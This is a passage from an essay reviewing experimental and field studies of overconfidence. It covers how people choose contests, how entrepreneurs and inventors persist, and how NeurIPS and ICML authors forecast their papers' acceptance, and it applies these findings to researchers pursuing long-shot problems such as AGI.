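Cain and colleagues tested this by giving 160 people recruited online two quizzes of ten puzzles each, one easy and one hard. Each person then chose which quiz to compete on, against the others in their group of 40 who made the same choice. One contest had a $90 prize and the other $45, and a higher rank meant a better chance of winning. About two-thirds chose the easy contest, and it made little difference whether that contest carried the larger prize (70%) or the smaller one (64%). An entry in the easy contest was worth $2.52 on average, about half as much as one in the hard contest ($5.09). Of the 107 people who chose the easy contest, 74 would have had better prospects in the hard one.

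On average, participants scored 6.96 on the easy quiz but thought they had scored 5.86, so overestimating their scores doesn't explain why they chose the easy contest. They also correctly expected it to be more crowded.

In a second experiment, another 160 people could also decline both contests and take a 10% chance of $15. The table shows how each group did on the hard quiz and what they believed about it.

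| Choice | People | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contest | 103 | 1.87 | 3.93 | 4.42 |
| Hard contest | 33 | 2.30 | 5.32 | 5.08 |
| Neither | 24 | 1.21 | 3.37 | 4.61 |

Everyone overestimated their score, but those who entered the hard contest did so most, by 3.0 points compared with about 2.1 for the others. They also scored 0.44 points above the overall average. They believed they were 0.24 points above it, so as a group they did not overestimate how well they did compared with others. Only 33 people entered the hard contest, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

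Half of the participants in this experiment had to estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing a contest themselves. This did not reduce entry into the easy contest, which 65% of them chose, compared with 64% of those who chose first. Cain and colleagues concluded that people do think about their competitors but underestimate them. If so, reminding researchers that a field is full of talented people may have little effect unless they also learn how good those people are.

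A similar pattern appears in real industries. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries, and compared the answers with records of new firms. In the ten industries that people rated easiest, such as food stores and gift shops, an average of about 570 firms started each year for every 10,000 existing firms, compared with about 270 in the ten rated hardest, such as forestry and metal mining. This is only a correlation, and an industry may look easy because many people enter it.

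### Confidence in oneself or relative to others

Bolger, Pulford and Colman (2008), in *Market entry decisions*, instead found that excess entry seemed to come from people's confidence in their own ability, regardless of how they thought they compared with others. They manipulated and measured the confidence of 96 people, who played 24 rounds of an entry game in which half of the rounds depended partly on skill.

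Cain and colleagues object that people overestimate themselves most on hard tasks, so if overestimation were the main cause of crowding, hard contests should be more crowded than easy ones. In their experiments, people's beliefs about how they ranked against others predicted their choice of contest better than their beliefs about their own scores.

Both findings could be right, since one comes from comparing people and the other from comparing tasks. Harder tasks tend to raise overestimation and lower overplacement, but among people facing the same task, those who overestimate their performance can also be the ones who overplace themselves. A study summarized by IESE Insight found that people who wrongly think they are above average mostly do so because they overestimate their own performance. The people who enter a hard contest may therefore be those with the most inflated view of what they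 can do, even if the difficulty deters most others.

Absolute confidence probably matters more in research than in these games. Somebody always wins a quiz, so only rank counts. A research problem such as AGI or alignment may be too hard for even the best person working on it, so researchers have to judge whether they can solve it at all.

### Optimism, precision and exploration

Overconfidence can also affect whether people try new approaches after they have started. Herz, Schunk and Zehnder (2013) argue in *How Do Judgmental Overconfidence and Overoptimism Shape Innovative Activity?* that overoptimism and overprecision have opposite effects. They use "overoptimism" to mean overrating one's abilities or chances, which is a form of overestimation.

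Suppose a known method earns 100 per period and there are five periods left. An untried idea earns either 20 or 140 per period, with equal chances, so trying it in the first period loses 20 on average. If it fails, the person can go back to the old method. If it succeeds, it earns an extra 40 in each of the remaining four periods, which adds 80 on average because the chance of success is one half. The expected gain from trying the idea is 60.

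An overprecise person might be right about the idea's average but think it will earn between 70 and 90, and so see no reason to try it. An overoptimistic person might think it averages 110, and would try it even if it could never beat the old method. Exploration is worthwhile because people can keep the good surprises and abandon the bad ones, so an overprecise person, who expects few surprises, sees little value in it.

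Herz and colleagues tested this on 119 students and 35 middle managers, who ran a virtual ice cream stand for 20 periods. Each participant received a letter from a previous manager describing a strategy that made a modest profit. They could fine-tune this strategy or look for a much better one by changing the location, flavor, price and other features. Only profits from the last ten periods counted towards their pay, so they had time to experiment.

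Afterwards, participants gave a range for each of ten questions that they were 90% sure contained the answer. For each additional answer that fell outside its range, they had stopped exploring about half a period earlier and tried 0.17 fewer flavors. They also tended to earn less, though this result was borderline. The evidence on overoptimism was weaker. For each additional item by which participants overestimated their score on a 12-item reasoning test, they tried 0.18 more flavors, but Herz and colleagues found no reliable effect on how long they explored or how much they earned.

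The experimenters did not assign participants their level of confidence, so some other trait could explain the results. The version Herz and colleagues published in 2014 therefore describes the results as associations. The game does seem relevant to work outside the laboratory, since managers who did well in it also got better ratings from their superiors for creativity and performance.

Overprecision is therefore an unlikely reason for taking up a long shot. It could do more harm later, if a researcher stays with one approach for years because they are too sure how the alternatives would turn out. Surveys that measure only optimism about success would not detect this overprecision.

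### From a quiz to a research problem

The sessions in New Zealand lasted 50 minutes and paid about NZ$14 on average, and people may think harder about a decision that will take up years of their lives. But players in these games knew the prizes and the rules for winning them, while researchers often don't know whether a problem can be solved or what a solution would be worth. This uncertainty makes researchers' estimates noisier, which increases the error among those who enter. It could also attract people who like betting on their skill at unknown odds. Researchers also get feedback much more slowly. Moore and Cain's players kept crowding into easy contests after 12 rounds of feedback, and few researchers attempt 12 long shots.

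Most participants in entry games have been students, but *Overconfidence, Misjudgment, and Market Entry* (2019) describes an experiment in Panama whose participants included full-time entrepreneurs, salespeople, MBA students and members of criminal gangs. Overconfidence predicted entry there as well.

The experiments on difficulty suggest that most people avoid a very hard problem, even when the prize is large. The few who attempt one may still overrate themselves. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* presents a model in which errors of judgement cause excess entry even though every potential entrant is underconfident.

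The normal model from the previous section shows how entrants can overrate themselves even when people on average underrate themselves. Suppose people estimate their own ability instead of a project's merit, and everyone then lowers their estimate by 1 because the problem looks so hard. People enter if they still rate themselves above 2, which only 1.7% do. These entrants rate themselves at 2.51 on average, but their true average is 1.75, so they overrate themselves by about 0.75 even though they are far more able than most people.

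Cain and colleagues did not find this kind of overplacement among those who chose the hard contest, but a third of participants entered it in one experiment and a fifth in the other. Selection for people who overrate themselves is much stronger when only one researcher in fifty takes up a problem.

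## Field studies of entrepreneurs and inventors

Many new business owners say they are almost certain to succeed, even though they risk their savings and years of work and so have good reason to judge the odds carefully. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, about two-thirds of them by starting a firm and most of the rest by buying one. The median owner worked at least 60 hours a week. 81% put their own business's odds of success at 7 in 10 or better, and 33% put them at 10 in 10. Only 39% gave "any business like yours" odds of at least 7 in 10.

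### Owners who are certain of success

On average, the owners put their own chances at 81% and those of a similar business at 59%. Their error is hard to measure because the survey didn't define success. Cooper and colleagues concluded from earlier studies that fewer than half of businesses last more than five years under the same owner, but some owners sell a thriving business or close it to retire. Later figures from Headd, cited in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, suggest that about half of firms close within four years and that owners regard about two-thirds of those closures as failures. By that measure about a third of firms fail, and the owners' average estimate was about 14 points too high, compared with 30 or more if every sale or closure counts as a failure.

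The owners who were certain they would succeed are harder to defend. About a third of them also thought that a business like theirs had no better than even odds. Owners' confidence also had little to do with how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues found that nine characteristics earlier studies had linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital, together explained 1% of the variation in owners' estimates of their own chances. Some owners may have known something encouraging about their firm that the survey didn't cover, but people weighing the evidence well would presumably have considered their capital and experience too.

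These findings don't show that optimists are more likely to start businesses. The median owner had been in business for a year by the time of the survey, and people tend to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it. Psychologists have observed this in job-seekers, voters and people betting on horses. An owner who had doubts at the start could have lost them by then. Some businesses started at the same time had probably closed already, so the survey missed their owners. It also had no comparison group of people who stayed in their jobs.

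Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship* reports that Puri and Robinson found American entrepreneurs more optimistic than people with similar finances and education. But the study looked at people who were already entrepreneurs, so the job might have made them optimistic.

### Optimism measured before entry

*Curb Your Enthusiasm: Optimistic Entrepreneurs Earn Less* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019) measured optimism using a British survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1991 to 2008. Interviewers asked people whether they expected to be better off, worse off or about the same financially in a year, then asked the next year how things had turned out. People who kept expecting improvements that didn't come scored high on optimism.

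Dawson and colleagues compared 618 employees who later started a business with 7,367 who remained employees. They measured optimism only while people were still employees, and left out the year before anyone became self-employed, in case an unexpected redundancy had made that year's forecast wrong.

The future owners were more optimistic than the lifelong employees by about an eighth of a standard deviation. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen future owner would be more optimistic than a randomly chosen lifelong employee only about 54% of the time. The true gap is probably larger, because a few yearly forecasts can't fully separate optimism from bad luck. About 7.6% of the sample became owners, and each extra standard deviation of optimism raised that chance by 1.3 percentage points.

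An earlier study of the same survey found that people's optimism rose further when they became self-employed and fell when they stopped, but stayed above that of people who had never been self-employed, according to de Meza, who worked on both studies. Self-employment therefore seems both to attract optimists and to make people more optimistic.

The optimists also earned less once they were self-employed. After adjusting for earlier pay, working hours and other characteristics, Dawson and colleagues found that owners one standard deviation more optimistic earned £283 a month less, about a fifth of average self-employment earnings. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about £1 to £564. A second estimate, which combined owners and employees, was a loss of £239, with a narrower margin of error. Owners with below-average optimism earned 32% more than those with above-average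 optimism. Among people who stayed employees, the optimists earned slightly more.

Optimists may earn less because they leave their jobs for worse business opportunities. Suppose someone's business would have to earn £2,000 a month to match their salary. A realist leaves only for a business that will earn at least that much, but someone who overestimates its earnings by £500 will leave for one that earns £1,500. If this is what happened, the people who started businesses were more optimistic and misjudged their earnings more. But optimists may also run their businesses less well, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

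Dawson and colleagues measured a general tendency to expect too much, which was also associated with divorce and heavy smoking. In Van den Steen's model, people can overrate the project they choose without having this tendency. A measure of general optimism would not capture this error, so the small gap in optimism between future owners and employees may understate how much founders overrate their own businesses.

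### From an application to a business

Americans who apply for a tax number for a new business can state how many people they expect to employ within a year. *Expectations versus Reality in Business Formation* (Dinlersoz and Ma, 2026) compares these expectations with outcomes for 17 million applications. On average, applicants expected more employees than they ended up with, mostly because many who expected to hire never did. But those who expected to hire and did usually ended up with more employees than they had predicted.

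For example, suppose 100 applicants each expect to employ four people, but 70 never open a business and the other 30 employ five people each. The applicants predicted 400 jobs and created 150, yet everyone who opened a business exceeded their forecast. Someone who surveyed only those 30 founders would conclude that founders underestimate how many people they will employ.

This pattern probably arises because applicants make their forecasts before they finally decide whether to open. In the meantime they learn about customers, premises and loans, and those who get good news are more likely to open, so their old forecasts look too low. The pattern therefore need not contradict the theory that people who go ahead with a project tend to be disappointed. Dinlersoz and Ma reproduce it with a model in which people start with different beliefs, learn, and drop out before entry if the news is bad.

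Among the businesses that became employers, those that had expected more employees did have more, but the difference was smaller than expected. If two forecasts differed by ten employees, for example, the actual numbers differed by fewer than ten on average. The normal model predicts this when people don't shrink noisy estimates.

These results cover hiring, not profit, and applying takes far less effort than a year of work. A related Census Bureau paper finds that local conditions affect applying and starting differently, so the two steps may also filter people differently. The equivalent for research would be a record of what people expected when they first proposed a project, including projects they never began. A survey of people already working on AGI leaves out everyone who considered it and decided against it.

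### Founders compared with managers

If risky work in particular attracts overconfident people, founders should be more overconfident than salaried managers. Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025) tested this in *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, using a survey of 2,404 entrepreneurs, managers and employees that rewarded accurate answers to the overconfidence questions. Entrepreneurs and managers were equally likely to overestimate their abilities and equally optimistic in general. Both groups were more overconfident and more optimistic than employees.

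Chochoiek and colleagues tentatively suggest that overconfidence is typical of people who make strategic decisions, whether or not they bear the full risk. Confident people may be more likely to seek authority or win promotion, or having authority may make people confident. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because its respondents already held these jobs.

Comparisons across other studies are more mixed. Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, followed about 1,000 firms in Utah for 13 months. The owners overestimated how fast their revenue would grow, whereas an earlier survey of large firms found no such bias on average. But finance chiefs at major corporations appear to have been at least as overprecise as the Utah owners when asked for ranges that should contain the right answer 80% of the time.

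If Chochoiek and colleagues are right, the head of a laboratory that works on a safe problem may be just as overconfident as the head of one that works on a long shot. Finding that AGI company founders are more optimistic than ordinary employees would therefore not show that the long odds attracted them. A better comparison would be with people who have similar authority but work on problems with better odds.

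### Independent inventors

Inventors who work alone resemble lone researchers more closely than shopkeepers do. Åstebro (2003), in *The return to independent invention*, studied 1,091 inventions, of which between 7% and 9% reached the market. Of the 75 marketed inventions for which he had returns, about 60% lost money, but six, or about 1 in 180 of all the inventions studied, earned returns above 1,400%. At most 30 or so of the 1,091 inventions, fewer than 3%, therefore made money.

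Someone who had invested in all of these inventions would have earned 11.4% a year before tax. This is more than a risk-free investment pays but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital funds. The average depends heavily on the six big winners. A similar sample could easily have had three or nine of them by chance, so the expected return on inventing is hard to estimate.

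The average also offers little comfort to an individual inventor, who can't spread money across a thousand inventions. Even among inventions that reached the market, the median return was negative. As with any long shot, though, poor results alone don't show that the inventors misjudged their odds.

### Carrying on after bad news

How inventors respond to expert advice reveals more about their beliefs. Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program, launched in 1976, rated inventions on 33 factors, according to a paper published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, surveyed inventors who had been advised to stop by experts whose ratings were good predictors. After that advice, 29% kept spending money on the project and 51% kept spending time.

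Optimistic inventors persisted more, as did those who had already spent more. After the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and inventors who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. The inventors were more overconfident than the general population, but overconfidence in their own judgement did not predict who carried on. The errors that lead people to take up a project may therefore differ from those that keep them working on it.

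Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, likewise found that optimism, but not overconfidence, made inventors more likely to continue after experts advised them to stop. Inventors with an illusion of control, an exaggerated belief in their power to influence events, were also more likely to continue. Those who had spent more time on an invention were more likely to discount the advice.

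Differences in persistence can quickly change who is left in a field. Suppose half of a group are optimists, and after each round of bad news, 40% of the optimists continue but only 20% of the others do. After one round, two-thirds of those who remain are optimists, and after two rounds, 80% are. A survey of those who remain would find mostly optimists, even if optimists had been no more likely than others to join.

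Persistence isn't always a mistake. Many people enjoy inventing and can do it in the evenings, which may be why more of them kept spending time than money. Someone may also have spent a lot on an invention because early tests went well, much as Chen and colleagues' rational simulated entrepreneurs persisted longer if they had paid more to enter. Johannes Müller-Trede of IESE Business School argues that considering past costs isn't always irrational. Optimism's effect is harder to explain this way, because Åstebro and colleagues measured people's general expectation that good things will happen, which good news about one invention would hardly change.

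More feedback might not have improved the inventors' judgment. Most business owners see their sales figures every month, yet Yang and colleagues found that business owners in Utah overestimated the next month's revenue growth by 5 percentage points on average. Even among firms at least seven years old, the median overestimate was 4 points. The owners also remembered their past forecasts as more accurate than they were, with a median recalled error of zero.

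Yang and colleagues then randomly chose some owners to receive monthly reminders of their actual forecast errors. The reminders did not reduce their overconfidence. Owners who blamed outside factors for their errors were more likely to overestimate in this group, but not in the control group. Van den Steen showed that even rational people will blame failure on outside causes, but the owners' flattering memories suggest that these owners were not simply weighing the evidence.

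Other owners received monthly prompts to write down a theory about their business and test it. Those who engaged more with the testing overestimated less. Those who engaged more with the theory became less overprecise but overestimated more, perhaps because writing one encouraged them to explain what made their business unique. Owners chose how much effort to put in, so Yang and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate these effects. The results are therefore less direct than a simple comparison of the groups.

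Competition may not drive overconfident owners out, either. According to Yang and colleagues, such owners work very long hours, which helps their firms survive by raising profits, before counting the value of the owner's time. But the extra profit may not be worth that time. After allowing for its value, the median owner expected to gain $3 from an additional hour of work. Yang and colleagues corrected for overoptimistic forecasts and estimated a loss of $70 instead, though the exact figure depends on their assumptions about what an hour is worth.

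### Other reasons to take a long shot

People might take long shots because they like the chance of a rare, large win. *Skewness seeking* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which both students and executives took more risk when a lottery offered such a win. Their choices reflected optimism and a tendency to treat different probabilities as more alike than they are, which gives too much weight to small chances, not a simple love of risk. Snowberg and Wolfers reached a similar conclusion about racetrack bettors. A taste for large wins may therefore come from misjudging the odds, such as treating a 1% chance as if it were larger, so the two explanations are not clearly separate.

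Risk tolerance is another possible explanation. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* reviews studies of risk attitudes and finds that most see no difference between entrepreneurs and other people, though these studies tend to leave out entrepreneurs who failed. But according to Dawson and colleagues, Hvide and Panos (2013) found that risk-tolerant people, as measured by whether they owned shares and how much they borrowed, were more likely to start businesses and earned less from them. Dawson and colleagues found the same pattern for optimists, so we can't tell from low earnings alone which trait is responsible. But a person who merely tolerates risk has no reason to keep making forecasts that are too high, as Dawson and colleagues' optimists did.

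Recessions provide a partial test, because they push people to start businesses they would not otherwise have started. Hacamo and Kleiner found that these people tended to be more risk-averse than voluntary founders but did at least as well in survival, growth, innovation and venture capital funding. This would make sense if voluntary founders include many who overrate their ideas. However, recessions also put talented people out of work, so the two groups may also have differed in ability.

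Many founders care about things other than money. Dawson and colleagues cite Hurst and Pugsley's finding that the most common reason for starting a business is a desire for autonomy. That could explain why people accept lower pay, but it doesn't explain why they expect to earn more than they do. Nonmonetary motives and optimism aren't always easy to separate, though, because hope can itself be a reward. *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2009) treats optimistic expectations as part of what founders get out of running a business. Similarly, someone who has spent years on a famous problem may have enjoyed the work partly because they expected to solve it.

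A long shot can also be worthwhile because a person can quit if it goes badly, just as someone trying a new method can return to the old one. Suppose a salaried job pays 100 a year for ten years. A new business pays 60 in its first year and then has a 10% chance of paying 200 a year for the remaining nine. If it fails, the founder goes back to a job that pays 100. The expected total is

60 + 0.1 × 9 × 200 + 0.9 × 9 × 100 = 1,050

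compared with 1,000 for staying in the job. Starting the business is worthwhile even though 90% of founders will quit after a year.

A snapshot of earnings would make these founders' choice look like a mistake. Ten of them would together spend ten years earning 60 and, on average, nine years earning 200, so more than half of the self-employed at any time would earn 60. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argued that such snapshots leave out the value of being able to quit. This may partly explain why the median self-employed American earns less than they would as an employee.

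The calculation depends on failed founders being able to return to jobs with similar pay. If they could find only jobs that paid 90, the expected total would fall to 969 and the attempt would no longer be worthwhile. The calculation also depends on people quitting when they get bad news. About 70% of the inventors did stop spending money, as this account predicts, but among the rest, the optimists spent the most.

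Being able to try a business and quit can justify a long shot, but it gives people no reason to overestimate their chances. Someone who starts a business as an experiment should know that it will probably fail. Yet a third of the owners in Cooper and colleagues' study said that success was certain, even though they had already been running their businesses for a while.

### Where researchers differ from founders

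Most researchers receive a salary whether or not their project succeeds, so they risk less on a long shot than a founder who has given up a job. Someone with a secure post may work on a long shot out of curiosity, without believing it is likely to succeed. In the normal model, entrants overrate their projects less when the bar for entry is lower, so secure salaries should reduce this kind of selection. It should be stronger among doctoral students and people on short contracts, who may not get another post if they have nothing to show for their work.

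Some people join a long shot as employees and don't choose the idea. For *Information Frictions and Employee Sorting between Startups*, Bryan, Hoffman and Sariri invited business school alumni to apply to 26 science-based start-ups through a job board. Some applicants, chosen at random, could see experts' ratings of each firm's science, business model or both. Those who could see the ratings applied much more often to the better-rated firms, partly because the ratings changed their beliefs about the firms' chances of a very large success. People choosing between employers seem more willing to act on expert opinion than inventors who have put money and time into their own idea.

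Researchers who need grants also face peer review before they start. If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging their scores makes the estimates less noisy and should reduce the number of overrated projects that go ahead. But reviewers who share a field's assumptions will also share its mistakes. A researcher with a secure salary and few expenses can also carry on after a rejection, as many inventors did when experts told them to stop.

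A failed founder can lose savings as well as time. When a research project fails, the funder loses the money and the researcher loses years of work. But the funder can spread its money across many projects, as Åstebro's hypothetical investor did across 1,091 inventions, and can come out ahead even if nearly all the projects fail. Most researchers have time for only a few attempts in a career. A long shot can therefore be a good bet for the funder but a bad one for the researcher.

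## How well scientists judge their own work

Researchers get criticism from experts throughout their careers, so they might judge their own work better than founders and inventors judge theirs. It takes decades to see whether a research career succeeded, but researchers learn within months whether a conference has accepted their paper. Most machine learning work appears at conferences rather than in journals, so researchers in the field care a great deal about these decisions.

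### What authors expected

In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences, how likely each of their papers was to be accepted. The question mentioned that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Authors answered within two weeks of the deadline, before any reviews came back, and the organizers promised that reviewers and co-authors would not see the answers.

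The survey produced 9,907 forecasts, each from one author about one paper. The median forecast was 70% and the mean was 67.7%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. More than 5% of forecasts were 100%, and fewer than 15% were below 40%.

The few papers that their authors gave about a 35% chance of acceptance or less were accepted roughly as often as forecast. Above that, the forecasts had no relation to the results, so papers given a 90% chance did no better on average than those given 50%.

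Rastogi and colleagues compared groups of authors by Brier score, where lower is better. The last two rows show what someone would have scored by giving every paper the same chance.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Authors invited to oversee reviewers | 0.33 |
| Authors invited to review | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.40 |
| Women | 0.44 |
| Anyone answering 50% every time | 0.25 |
| Anyone answering 21% every time | 0.19 |

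The gap between women and men is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could explain the gap between the two senior groups. Both senior groups did better than authors whom the conference had not invited to review, which might be because experience improves judgment or because senior authors' papers get in more often. Someone who answers 70% every time scores 0.39 if a quarter of their papers get in and a better 0.33 if 40% do, even though their judgment is no better.

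Authors submitted only 26.7% of the possible forecasts. For the average across all authors to have been accurate, the missing forecasts would have had to average about 11%, which is hard to believe. The authors who answered were also no more successful than the rest, since 27% of their forecasts were for papers that were accepted. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked.

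Missing information may explain part of the chemistry students' optimism about academic jobs, but it doesn't explain the NeurIPS authors' optimism, because they could see the acceptance rate. They may have thought that the rate didn't apply to a paper as good as theirs. That would resemble reference group neglect, because the 21% rate already refers to papers that somebody thought good enough to submit, so having a paper worth submitting is no reason to expect better odds.

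### Whether noisy reviewing explains the gap

Chance in peer review may make decisions hard for authors to predict. Two experiments at NeurIPS measured how much decisions depend on it. In 2014, the program chairs sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

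When one committee in 2021 accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a statistical study of another large conference, ICLR, simulated pairs of committees with three reviewers per paper and found about the same rate of disagreement.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the reviewers' opinions. They treated each score as a sum,

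score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

and estimated the variances of the three parts as 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they had corrected for leniency, half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share.

Noise on this scale helps explain why authors can't tell which of their papers will be accepted, but not why they expect most of them to be. If authors knew each paper's exact chance of acceptance, allowing for the luck of who reviewed it, their forecasts would average about 26%. Noise should also pull individual forecasts towards that figure, because it raises the chances of weak papers and lowers those of strong ones.

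Before seeing any reviews, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance. A paper that one committee had already accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by a second. Half of the authors' forecasts were 70% or higher, so if those forecasts had been accurate, at least 35% of all papers would have been accepted, even if the rest had no chance.

Researchers can estimate the noise in reviewing quite well. Before the 2014 results came out, one chair predicted that the committees would disagree about 25% of the papers and the other predicted 20%, while the median forecast on a public forecasting site was around 30%. These were different people from the 2021 authors, but it seems that people can know how uncertain reviewing is and still expect their own papers to be accepted.

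Noise in peer review doesn't fully explain why authors have trouble predicting which of their papers will be accepted. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that if a second committee also accepted just one of two such papers, it would choose the one the first committee rejected only about 15% of the time. This estimate assumes that one author's papers differ in quality as much as any other papers do. If they are more alike, a second committee would reverse the first one's choice more often.

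The committees were also sure of themselves. In *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of a paper on which the two had disagreed. Members called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. The members who replied may have been unusually careful, but they are unlikely to have been right so much more often than their counterparts.

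The committees disagreed most about the most selective awards. In the 2021 experiment, each committee recommended about 3% of the papers for a talk or a "spotlight". When one committee recommended a paper, the chance that the other did too was only 11%. Even an author with very good evidence that a paper is exceptional should therefore expect it to miss out. The same may be true of long shots, if success depends as much on luck.

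### Right about the order, wrong about the level

Authors can misjudge the odds of all their papers and still know which is best. If an author gives two papers chances of 75% and 65% when the true chances are 30% and 20%, both estimates are 45 points too high but in the right order.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested this kind of knowledge at another large machine learning conference. Just after the deadline, they asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers by quality, and told them the rankings would not affect decisions. 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. ICML accepted 38% of the papers authors ranked highest and 26% of those they ranked lowest.

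The authors also had a fair idea of how often reviewers would disagree with them. On average, they put the chance that the paper they ranked lowest would score at least as well as the one they ranked highest at 36.6%. This happened to 42.2% of them. They were slightly too sure of their rankings, but the error of about 6 points is far smaller than the error of more than 40 points at NeurIPS.

*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) judged the papers by how often other researchers cited them over the next 16 months. The usable data covered 797 of the authors and 1,527 papers. The table compares the average citations of each author's top and bottom papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the final review score.

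| Papers | Sorted by | Top paper | Bottom paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted | Review score | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | Author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected | Review score | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Authors' rankings predicted citations better than review scores did. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one of their authors.

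Among accepted papers, however, the advantage of authors' rankings over review scores depends on one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but reviewers scored it lower than their other submissions. If it counts once in each average, removing it would make the averages roughly 24 and 14 by authors' rankings and 26 and 14 by review score. The result for rejected papers is more reliable because it depends less on any single paper.

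It may also be easy to predict a paper's citations better than review scores do. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between review scores and citations seven years later for the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, although scores did predict citations for the rejected papers.

Authors might also make their favorite paper successful by promoting it. The citation gap remained when Su and colleagues excluded self-citations, and authors had not posted their favorites online noticeably earlier than their other papers. These checks can't rule out that authors gave more talks about their favorites.

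Authors' rankings of their own papers are far from perfect. When two co-authors at NeurIPS each ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference's decisions. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that papers may have no single true quality.

The ICML researchers' method corrects review scores using an author's ranking of their own papers, and ignores how good the author thinks the papers are. Suppose four papers by one author score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third is better than the second. The method makes the smallest changes that fit the author's ranking, so the second and third papers both get 5.5. An author who believes all four papers are brilliant doesn't get higher scores as a result. In May 2026, Su, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Rejoinder* that ICML was using these corrected scores in its decisions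 that year. They were more cautious about asking authors to predict their own results, because they considered optimism bias unavoidable.

A researcher choosing between two long shots only needs to rank them correctly. Deciding whether to attempt either one requires judging how promising they are in absolute terms, which authors do badly. Researchers could therefore choose sensibly among approaches to a problem even if too many of them work on that problem. But authors ranked finished papers, and comparing projects before starting them is probably harder.

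### Errors in other sciences

Physicists have long been too sure of their measurements. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986, reprinted 2012) compared published margins of error with later evidence. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2% of the time. In seven smaller sets, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. This is overprecision, which Bailey later also found in pairs of measurements, and it occurred in a field where other laboratories regularly check results.

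In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer experts to forecast the results of attempts to repeat well-known mouse experiments in their field. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as before. None of the five repeats with results at the time found a statistically significant effect or one as large as the original.

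If each repeat had an independent 75% chance of succeeding, all five would fail only about once in 1,000 times. But the same project organized all five, so one fault in its methods could have affected several of them, and critics called two uninterpretable. When every repeat fails, the most pessimistic forecaster gets the best score, even if they can't tell good experiments from bad ones.

Benjamin and colleagues recruited each expert because of work related to particular experiments. The experts were more optimistic about the experiments closest to their own work without being more accurate, which is some evidence against the expertise explanation, that insiders are optimistic because they know more. They gave a chance of at least 75% in 63% of forecasts about the closest experiments, compared with 51% of forecasts about the others. Their forecasts of significance were somewhat less accurate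 for the closest experiments, with a Brier score of 0.61 compared with 0.52, although that difference could be due to chance.

By contrast, experts with higher general standing in the field, as measured by h-index, were more pessimistic and more accurate. The h-index reflects how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. Experts who were most confident in their forecasts were less accurate. Knowing a topic well may therefore be a different skill from judging evidence well, and it could come with an attachment to the topic.

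Researchers also tend to think well of their own field. Of the Swedish researchers surveyed by Lindkvist and colleagues, 29% said that people in their field followed good research practice more than people in other fields did, and 8% said they followed it less. Those who rated themselves highly compared with their colleagues were only slightly more likely to rate their field highly (a correlation of 0.14), so the two judgments seem to be largely separate.

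Seniority did not make scientists more modest in every respect. *Biases in ecological research* reports that ecologists saw a much lower risk of bias in their own studies than in other people's. This gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers, and twice as large among men as among women, whereas at NeurIPS women's forecasts were slightly worse than men's. Seniority may have had a different effect here because conferences tell authors which papers they have rejected, but nobody routinely tells scientists which of their studies were biased.

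### Programmers working with AI tools

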